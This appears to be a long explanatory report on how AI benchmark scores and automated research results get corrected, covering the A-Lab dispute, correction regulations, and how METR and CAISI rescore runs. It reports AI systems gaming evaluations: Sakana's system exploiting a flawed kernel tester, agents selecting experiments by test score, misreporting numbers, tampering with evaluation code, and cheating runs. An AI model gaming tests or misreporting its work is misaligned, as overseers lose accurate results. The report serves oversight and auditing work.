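One recommended way to validate a scanner is to sample both the transcripts it flagged and those it didn't, and to hide its verdicts from the human reviewers. The same method works for a rescored log if the sample includes grades that didn't change.

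### A minimal record for one rescoring

Each revision needs its own record. If the owner of the benchmark in the hash-chain example corrects the answer key and then removes five items, that makes two records. The first could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 10:32 UTC |
| Benchmark version | 3-A before, 4-A after |
| Stored transcripts | File name and hash; no model rerun |
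| Old score | 150 of 200, none unscored |
| New score | 156 of 200, none unscored |
| Changed items | Identifiers of ten items, with old and new grades and reference answers |
| Reason | Ten reference answers were wrong |
| Search for errors | Two mathematicians checked all 200 items without seeing any model's answers |
| Grader | Name and version of the grading program, unchanged |
| Author | Name and login of the person who made the change; no AI system involved |
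| Previous record | Hash of the entry with the first score |
| Outside copy | Who received the hash of this record, and when |

If the grader is a judge model, the grader field must also include the exact model version, provider, prompt and settings, and the log must keep every old and new verdict. If an AI system suggested or made the change, the author field must name the system and state what it did.

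An Inspect log can supply the transcripts, versions, scores and grader. The person who rescores it has to add the reason, the search method, any old reference answers that are no longer in the log, and the hashes.

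## What have failures in automated research shown?

Several research results from automated pipelines later turned out to be wrong or unsupported. In most of these cases, the result was already faulty when first recorded. In a few, people later replaced a published result. Pipelines therefore need better checks before publication to catch faulty results, and a record of old values to show when a result has been replaced.

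### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix and heat powders. Software then analyses each product and decides what to try next. In November 2023 its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, according to Chemistry World (2024). That is a success rate of 71%.

The evidence came from X-ray diffraction, in which a powdered crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab team had automated Rietveld refinement, in which software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match supports the model but doesn't prove it, because different arrangements of atoms can give almost the same pattern.

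Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after publication, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University suggested that they check it together. This led to a paper by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The A-Lab team had classed 36 compounds as full successes, including two made with human help. Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of them, and many had more than one.

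| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure file differs from the original prediction | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerned how metals were arranged in the crystals. The prediction software had proposed crystals in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, but chemists already knew compounds in which the same metals are scattered at random over those positions. Nothing in the X-ray patterns suggested that the robots had made anything other than these known compounds. Five of the products appear to be relatives of Naples yellow, a family of pigments that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

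The eight changed structure files come closest to a rewritten result. The predicted form of one compound, Mg₃NiO₄, should produce extra peaks, including one near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern lacked them, and the structure file published with the paper described a disordered crystal that wouldn't produce them. The A-Lab team had disclosed its general rule of switching to disordered versions when it suspected disorder had caused a poor fit, but Leeman and colleagues had to compare the files with the predictions to see how the rule affected each compound.

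They also had to reconstruct the measurements from graphs in the paper's supplement. Their software couldn't reliably trace the dots that marked the measured values, so they traced the fitted curve and the leftover error and added the two together. This was possible only because the supplement included both curves, and they say the resulting data were poorer than the originals.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat describes the new data as evidence that the products had the right ingredients, but that doesn't settle the main dispute about how the ingredients were arranged.

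Nature published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and four that the X-ray data could not confirm, which left 41 − 1 − 4 = 36. They also dropped the first of these from the list of targets, so the success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

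The A-Lab team also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials", explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. The team maintains that the platform identified 36 compounds correctly, whereas Leeman and colleagues thought it had misidentified most of them. Reviewers assessed the team's new analysis, which gives it more weight than the LinkedIn reply, but the two sides still appear to disagree.

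People made this revision and documented it well. Readers can find the old and new counts, the reasons, and an annotated copy that marks the changes in the text. But copies elsewhere are not updated automatically. A US Department of Energy database still lists the paper under its first title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, with an abstract that introduces the A-Lab as a way of making new materials.

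Microsoft used its MatterGen model to predict a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and experimenters then made a disordered form of it. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Outsiders found the fault in another widely publicised result within days. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models write and improve kernels, small programs that run calculations on GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) described it as the first comprehensive system of its kind. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

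Some of the speedups Sakana reported weren't real, because its AI system had exploited a weakness in the software that tested its kernels. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a user of X discovered this by examining the kernels. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, another user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. Clark's newsletter came out on 24 February, four days after the date of Sakana's paper.

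Sakana apologised, strengthened its testing software and promised to revise both the paper and the results. One news story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, now has the company's statement above the original article, so readers can see what Sakana first claimed and why the claim no longer holds.

The AI system exploited the flaw, but it did not alter a result already on record. The flawed test produced wrong scores from the start, and people published them. Sakana could rescore the stored kernels with the repaired software, but that would not show what the system can do, because it had built later kernels from earlier ones that did well on the flawed test. To find that out, Sakana would have to rerun the whole search.

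### A controlled test of two AI scientists

In both of those cases, outsiders had to work backwards from a finished result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) instead set up experiments in which they knew beforehand what a sound result would look like. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can plan a study, write the code, run the experiments and draft a paper.

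Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns to classify the rows from labelled examples. The researchers then ran four tests, one for each way a study might go wrong.

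**Choice of benchmark.** The systems had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 that varied in difficulty. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order, each with a previous best score that Luo and colleagues had made up. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets. The easiest of five levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices when it could see the previous best scores, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't.

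Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every wrong label, so it should score about 70% when 30% of the labels are wrong. A score well above that could mean the system had used the test labels during development.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 looked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. But in seven of the 40 runs, the system used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset. Neither of the two affected Agent Laboratory papers disclosed this, and some of the affected papers from The AI Scientist v2 didn't either.

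In four of the seven runs, the problem was visible in the score. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.48% once, far above the ceiling. The other three scores would have looked normal. They were 80.3% with a ceiling of 80%, 71% with a ceiling of 70%, and 66%, which is below its ceiling. On the full test set of 10,000 items, a score could easily exceed its ceiling by 0.3 points by chance, and might exceed it by 1 point. A reader could tell only from the code and logs that these scores came from different data.

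**Choice of metric.** The systems could report either of two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues placed the incorrect labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. If a system were selecting results to look good, it would tend to report the higher one.

Which measure Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which its instructions listed them. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when its value was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the shape measure in three. The shape measure was higher in those three runs, which would fit selective reporting, but three runs are too few to tell. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs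 and substituted others, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but a reader expecting one of the two specified measures would have been given a different one.

**Choice of experiment.** Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. Researchers normally make such choices with validation data and keep the test data for a single final check. To find out which data the systems used to choose, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

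| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The selections changed sharply, especially for The AI Scientist v2, which picked the experiment with the best test score about half the time. If the test scores had played no part, the selections would have stayed about the same.

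Selecting by test score favours lucky results. Suppose five programs each have a 70% chance of getting any item right, and their errors are independent. The best of the five will score about 72.4% on average on a test of 500 items and about 70.5% on a test of 10,000, so the bias is larger on smaller tests. Nobody has altered the reported number, and rescoring the program on the same test would give the same result. The number is misleading because the paper leaves out the other four experiments, much as a company can test many private variants of a model and publish only the best.

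### What an auditor could see

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, rising from 45.5% to 80.0%. This makes sense, because a paper rarely shows how the code split the data. But Luo and colleagues planted many of the faults themselves, since the systems seldom or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own. They also edited the logs to match the planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

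The auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects even when it had the logs and code. If a conference received 1,000 AI-written papers and 100 of them had one of these faults, then at the study's overall rates the auditor would flag about 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the sound ones. Most of its flags would be wrong, though they could help people decide where to look first.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Automated research systems also go out of date quickly. In their own study, Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote code for The AI Scientist v2, because it was no longer supported.

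### Conclusions that depend on who labels the text

People can also choose among automated results without realising how much the choice matters. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example to mark which sentences in a party manifesto are right-wing, and then run statistical tests on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for cases in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

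Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels, and checked whether both gave the same answer at the usual 5% significance level.

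The model's labels could lead to three kinds of wrong conclusion:

- a false positive, when only the model's labels show a significant difference
- a miss, when only the human labels show one
- a reversal, when both show one but in opposite directions

False positives can occur only where the human labels show no difference, and the other two only where they do. Baumann and colleagues therefore averaged the error rates for these two groups of hypotheses. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the overall rate was

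(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 ≈ 31%.

The smallest models led to wrong conclusions about half the time, hardly better than random labels, which did so 52.6% of the time. The rate also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some judgments of ideology. Accurate labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen because a few errors concentrated in one group of texts can create or hide a difference between groups.

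Anyone could nearly always get the answer they wanted by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. At least one combination produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference, and at least one hid the difference for 98.1% of the hypotheses that had one. Each task had at least 90 combinations, which makes these figures less surprising, but both rates were still close to 70% with only the seven best models.

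Human labels helped most with false positives. Researchers who used only 100 randomly chosen texts with human labels got false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% for those who mixed human and model labels without a correction. But a small sample misses many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

Statistical corrections that use human labels to adjust for the model's mistakes also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The better method therefore depends on whether false positives or missed differences would do more harm.

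Baumann and colleagues calculated these rates by treating the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed. The models they tested were from the GPT-4o generation. Newer models probably do better, although in this study the gains from larger models were already shrinking.

Baumann and colleagues created all these errors themselves, so the study doesn't show how many published findings are wrong. Such errors would be hard to spot, because a paper that reports one model and one prompt looks the same whether the researcher tried one combination or 90. If a research group later relabels its data with a newer model, its conclusion can change even if the texts and the statistical test stay the same. To trace the change, readers need both sets of labels and a list of every combination the group tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the combinations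 in advance and reporting the results of all of them.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

By 2026, more capable agents were writing complete research papers, and some misreported their own results. In a benchmark called Into the Unknown, nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked whether each write-up matched the agent's files. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed.

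In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the judge rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. More often, a paper's description differed slightly from what the agent had done. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when there had been nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors and 158 came from the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and six didn't appear in any usable source. One paper reported a baseline's score as the score of its new method. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values that belonged to something else.

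That estimate is weaker evidence against invention than it seems. The agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed numbers from the papers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files. In one of their examples, a paper reported an overhead of 1.57 and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The agent may have copied the wrong line or invented the number. The score that belonged to the rival method is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

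Searching the files for a number is a poor way to check it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, then tests whether slightly different numbers would fit as well. It certified 85 of the hand-labelled results, and 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at a number but isn't evidence that it is wrong.

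The program and the judge sometimes rated the same agent very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of the judge's integrity criteria, but the program could certify only 14% of its numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. One likely reason is that the judge applied only two or three criteria about where numbers came from to each paper, so it mostly checked headline figures. The number of passes also depended on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions in a different setup, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

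GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it had the most passes, 11 out of 15. It may have favoured its own work, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole lead because Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked the OpenAI agents first.

### Did agents rewrite earlier results?

Other work from 2026 supports the finding that agents often misreport what they did. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that agents fabricated results and routinely failed to report experiments faithfully. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement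 remained. Luo and colleagues had found the same fault in older systems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides a counterexample, based on two agent-written papers and a review of the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings, although seven of eleven respondents had expected an agent to cherry-pick its results. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result. Their revisions brought the claims closer to the evidence, came before publication, and were recorded in the logs. Two papers are too few to show how common this is.

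These studies document selection and misreporting, but in none of the cases described here did an agent overwrite a stored result. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Atinafu and Cohen, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite as finding that agents tamper with evaluation code when they have the opportunity. Such tampering can corrupt new scores but doesn't replace those already recorded.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't silently revise results, because most of the checks would miss it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared each finished paper with the result files the agent left behind. If an agent had changed a value in a file and then copied it into the paper, the two would match and their program could certify the number. Only an outside copy of each result, made when the agent first saved it, would reveal the change.

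## What do existing rules require when a result is corrected?

Drug regulators, medical laboratories and scientific journals had rules for correcting results long before anyone tested a language model. The rules described here allow corrections but specify what must be preserved and, in some cases, who must be told.

### Drug research

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, issued in 1978 and amended in 1987, governs how laboratories record safety studies of drugs and other products in animals and other non-human test systems. For automated data, it requires anyone who changes an entry to leave the original readable and to record the reason, the date and the person responsible, which is roughly the information a silent revision leaves out.

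A second, more general regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that companies must keep under other FDA regulations or submit to the agency (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). Most AI benchmarks fall outside it, but it would probably cover electronic test results that a company sends the FDA for a diagnostic AI system.

Under Part 11, the company's software must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail showing when people created, modified or deleted an entry. Changes may not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Unlike the older regulation, the audit-trail clause doesn't require a reason for a change, so a trail could show that somebody changed a score from 0.40 to 0.95 at 10:32 but not why.

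Part 11 is stricter about signatures. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The company must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. For a benchmark, this would prevent someone from silently reusing a manager's approval of a 78% score for a later score of 80%.

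Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company must verify beforehand. A signature that doesn't use biometrics must have at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and must be set up so that using someone else's signature requires at least two people working together. The author field in an Inspect log would not meet this standard, because anyone can type any name into it.

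Part 11 requires a company to keep its hardware, software and documentation available for FDA inspection. It doesn't require the company to give outsiders a copy or a hash of its records, even when the people responsible for the records also control access to them. An AI company that adopted Part 11's audit trail without outside inspection would leave out the check that the rule relies on.

Corrections to finished reports follow a separate procedure. FDA's *Records and Reports* compares the agency's rules with those of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All three call for a signed and dated amendment that gives the reasons for the correction. The EPA's rule, in eCFR, also requires both the laboratory and the study's sponsor to keep the report and every amendment. Under the US rules, if a laboratory closes, its raw data go to the sponsor's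 archive. Nobody has to take over a benchmark's transcripts when its owner stops maintaining it.

### Medical test results

Laboratories that test patient samples have a further duty, because a doctor may already have acted on the wrong result. When such a laboratory finds an error in a result it has reported, a US regulation, 42 CFR 493.1291, requires it to promptly notify the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report, and keep copies of both the original and corrected reports.

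CMS (2025), the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, explains the regulation in guidance for its inspectors. The new report must show the corrected result and be clearly marked as corrected. Inspectors also ask how the laboratory stops the incorrect original from going out again. A wrong normal range counts as an error even if the measurement was right. A benchmark's human baseline is similar to a normal range, since changing it can alter what a model's score appears to mean.

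Laboratories that send samples elsewhere for testing may not revise the results they pass on or any information directly related to interpreting them. If they transcribe the results, they must copy them exactly. The same rule would be useful for AI companies that print a rival's score from a public leaderboard. A company that thought the score was wrong could publish its own measurement separately, but it could not adjust the leaderboard score it reports.

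The retention rule published by FindLaw (2025) requires a laboratory to keep its original and corrected reports for at least two years, or ten years for pathology. Two years would be too short for some research results. Nature corrected the A-Lab paper 26 months after publication, by which time a laboratory following the two-year minimum could have destroyed the evidence.

The duty to notify is harder to apply to benchmarks than the duty to keep copies. A medical laboratory knows who ordered each test, while a leaderboard's operator doesn't know who has read or quoted a score. The operator could still notify the model's developer and anyone who signed up for alerts, and put a notice beside the new score for everyone else.

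### A dispute over replacement reports

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory must meet it to be accredited under it, and customers or regulators may insist on accreditation, but the standard itself isn't a law. When a laboratory amends or reissues a report, clause 7.8.8.1 requires that "any change of information shall be clearly identified", with the reason given where appropriate. Clause 7.8.8.3 requires a complete new report to have its own identifier and refer to the report it replaces.

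The ISO group that maintains ISO/IEC 17025 said in June 2024 that a complete new report does not also have to show what changed. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes this answer in *50.1 Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* but disagrees. It argues that the clauses on identifying changes and on issuing new reports work together, because otherwise the new report would lack relevant information about the change.

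European Accreditation's interpretation protects readers much better. Under the ISO group's interpretation, a laboratory could meet the clause with a new number and a reference to an old report that the reader may not have. The disagreement also shows that a rule can easily require a version label without requiring the information that makes the label useful.

The table applies the laboratory rules to the benchmark from the first section, whose score rose from 150 of 200 (75%) to 156 of 195 (80%).

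| Rule | What the benchmark's owner would have to do |
|---|---|
| FDA rule on automated entries | Leave 150 of 200 readable, and record the reason, the date and the person responsible |
| FDA rule on final reports | Issue a signed and dated amendment that identifies the corrected part and gives the reasons |
| Rule for medical laboratories | Notify whoever ordered the test, send a report marked as corrected, and keep both versions |
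| ISO/IEC 17025, as the ISO group reads it | Issue a new report with its own identifier and a reference to the old one |
| ISO/IEC 17025, as European Accreditation reads it | Do the same, and also identify the changed score and, where appropriate, the reason |

None of these rules clearly requires owners to explain how they searched for errors, so an owner who checked only one model's failures could still comply.

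### Corrections in journals

Journals rely mainly on voluntary standards. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets minimum standards for correcting errors of fact. The journal should publish a notice as soon as possible that cites the original article and details the changes, and should list the notice in a table of contents so that indexing services find it. It should also post a new version of the article that lists the changes and their dates.

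The committee distinguishes errors from matters of debate and evolving methods. The latter two belong in letters or new publications. Benchmarks need a similar distinction. METR's faulty penalty was an error that needed a correction, while Epoch AI's move to a Bayesian index was a change of method. But both changed scores that people had already quoted, so readers needed the date of the change and the old values.

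Publishers don't always follow their own standards. René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 study and asked about them on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers. Retraction Watch reports that an author promised to check the data. When Aquarius looked again a month later, someone had replaced the figure without a notice. The journal published a notice in July 2024, after Aquarius complained.

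This led to *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024), the study of silently changed articles described in the first section. They collected cases they had found themselves and others from PubPeer and the social media accounts of people who investigate research misconduct. For the 2026 update, Aquarius and colleagues also searched PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum" and "no corrigendum".

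The method can show that silent changes happen, but not how often. Nobody knows how many articles the searchers could have compared, and more cases will be found in journals that attract more scrutiny. In the first survey, 76 of the 131 articles (58%) came from a single journal, the Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology, so the total is weak evidence about journals in general.

The cases also vary in seriousness. Of the 32 in the update, eight involved the content of an article and 19 its editorial record. All 19 came from the publisher MDPI, and 16 were the articles it had moved out of special issues. The Directory of Open Access Journals can remove a journal from its list if a special issue's editors are authors of more than 25% of the articles in that issue. Moving articles out lowers that share, so a change can matter a great deal to a journal's standing without altering any scientific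 result.

Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but the update lists three more Elsevier articles with images that changed without one. A written policy evidently isn't enough if readers can't see an article's history. Aquarius and colleagues recommend that publishers use submission systems that log every change publicly.

Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, would allow trivial changes without a notice, such as the missing middle initial that a journal silently added to one of Rohrer's own papers. Rohrer argues that readers have limited attention, so journals need a complete version history and guidelines on which changes to flag. The same division seems sensible for benchmarks. The log can record every change, including spelling corrections, while a notice appears only when a score, a ranking or the meaning of a score has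 changed.

A correction notice can still mislead readers. Tom Heyman, a methodologist who criticised publishers' silent corrections, told Retraction Watch that public notices regularly describe changes as minor, and that some of these changes may still affect the conclusions. He suggested asking peer reviewers to assess corrections, which journals don't usually do.

### Rules for AI evaluations

The guidance closest to this subject comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, with comments due by 31 March 2026. NIST intends it for voluntary adoption, so it creates no enforceable duty to keep old scores or announce new ones.

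Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability, alongside accuracy, as a main objective of evaluations. If evaluators reported how much results vary from run to run, readers could more easily tell a revised score from ordinary noise, but they would still need a separate record of the revision.

International guidance is also limited. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document that excludes the design of new evaluations, the interpretation of results and the testing of AI agents. The document refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and other documents for the extra problems of testing agents.

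The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on those who provide or use AI systems, but not on independent benchmark owners. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. These logs record events while the system is in use, so they would seldom contain a benchmark score.

The Act's documentation duty is more relevant. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers must also keep the documentation up to date, but the Act has no specific procedure for a test report that is later replaced. These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2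 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under other provisions, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document how they tested a model and what the results were, keep this documentation up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

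That commitment comes closest to preserving an old score. If a company changed a result in its model documentation, the earlier version should still exist and the EU's AI Office could ask for it. But the public has no general right to see either version. A number published in a launch post or on an independent leaderboard also might never have been in the documentation.

New York's RAISE Act applies to large developers of the most advanced models and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required these developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law on frontier AI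 more closely.

California's law mainly covers published safety frameworks, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents. It has no equivalent duty to keep every test result, but it requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A comparable rule for scores would have required OpenAI to explain the changes in its GPT-6 Astra launch post. Neither the California law nor the EU provisions clearly require a company to tell readers that it has changed a published benchmark score.

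### Should AI evaluators copy the laboratories?

The main argument for copying these rules is that they permit rapid correction. A medical laboratory must correct a wrong result promptly and keep the old one, but it doesn't have to wait for a committee to consider the change. Benchmark owners could do the same, and the FDA's rule on automated entries shows that the principle doesn't depend on paper records or manual measurements.

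The objection about cost was also raised against Part 11, which critics said would be expensive and hamper innovation with little benefit to health, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026). In 2003 the FDA announced that it would interpret the regulation narrowly and, for the time being, would not enforce its requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying. IntuitionLabs sells software to drug companies and reports the complaints without measuring the costs, but the FDA's decision suggests that the agency took the complaints seriously.

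Despite this retreat, Part 11 remained in effect, and companies still had to follow the underlying regulations on manufacturing and laboratory practice, which have their own record-keeping requirements. The history is therefore a better argument against requiring elaborate checks of every computer system than against keeping the original value when a result is changed.

Validation would be especially awkward for AI evaluators. Part 11 requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance. An evaluation team may change its harness every week, and repeating a long approval process each time could delay fixing a known fault. It could also encourage the team to keep using an outdated harness or leave small errors uncorrected.

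A narrower rule could apply only after a score is published. Before that, a team could change its settings and regrade answers freely as long as it kept its working logs. After publication, software would save the old value, the new value, the time and the user's login, and a person would only have to write the reason. If a new judge changed the scores of 500 models, the owner could write one explanation and attach a software-generated table of all the old and new scores.

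Even this narrower rule would impose some burden. Storing transcripts for years takes space, and some contain private questions or dangerous instructions that the owner can't publish. Small academic groups may also lack someone to maintain the archive. A rule that required keeping the old scores and a hash of the transcripts would be easier to follow than one that required publishing everything, but outsiders could check less.

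The rules could also encourage box-ticking, because an evaluator can comply by typing "error corrected" in the reason field. European Accreditation notes in a separate answer that ISO/IEC 17025 does not specify which reasons justify reissuing a report. Evaluators would find it harder to enter meaningless old values or lists of affected items, because readers can compare these with the published scores.

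Signatures under Part 11 can help establish who approved a record, when, and in what capacity, but a valid signature doesn't show that the signer examined the result.

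## When does human approval of a revised result mean something?

Human approval of a revised result is meaningful only if the approver could have found a mistake and was free to refuse. The first condition is harder to meet now that AI models propose many of the revisions. Reviewers who once worked out grades themselves now often just accept or reject a suggested grade, and in experiments, people accept many wrong suggestions.

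### How METR rescores suspect runs

METR measures a model's time horizon from about 1,000 runs. In some runs the model cheats, passing by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules. METR searches for these runs with language models and keywords, and people flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and finalise any rescoring. The runs alone could take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software and tasks break and need repairs.

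AI models therefore suggest some of the revisions, but people decide on them. Their decisions can matter more than anything else in the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
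|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which explains why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement.

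Two reviewers could agree about every run and still calculate time horizons 60 hours apart if they counted suspect runs differently, so they also have to approve the counting rule. METR's standard rule already existed when the Sol results came in, which made it harder to choose a rule to get a particular result. But a review of flagged runs can't correct a run that nobody flagged, and METR doesn't say how many unflagged runs people read.

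### CAISI's AI reviewers

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many stored transcripts for people to read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used three AI models to review them. Each model received a transcript, its original score, information about the intended solution and a rubric with examples. For any cheating it found, the model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averaged the three scores and counted cases with an average of at least 5.

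Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published the share of transcripts in which cheating produced a successful solution. The last column below shows how often a person who read 100 random transcripts would miss every such case.

| Benchmark | Successes due to cheating | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, first type of cheating | 0.1% | 90% |
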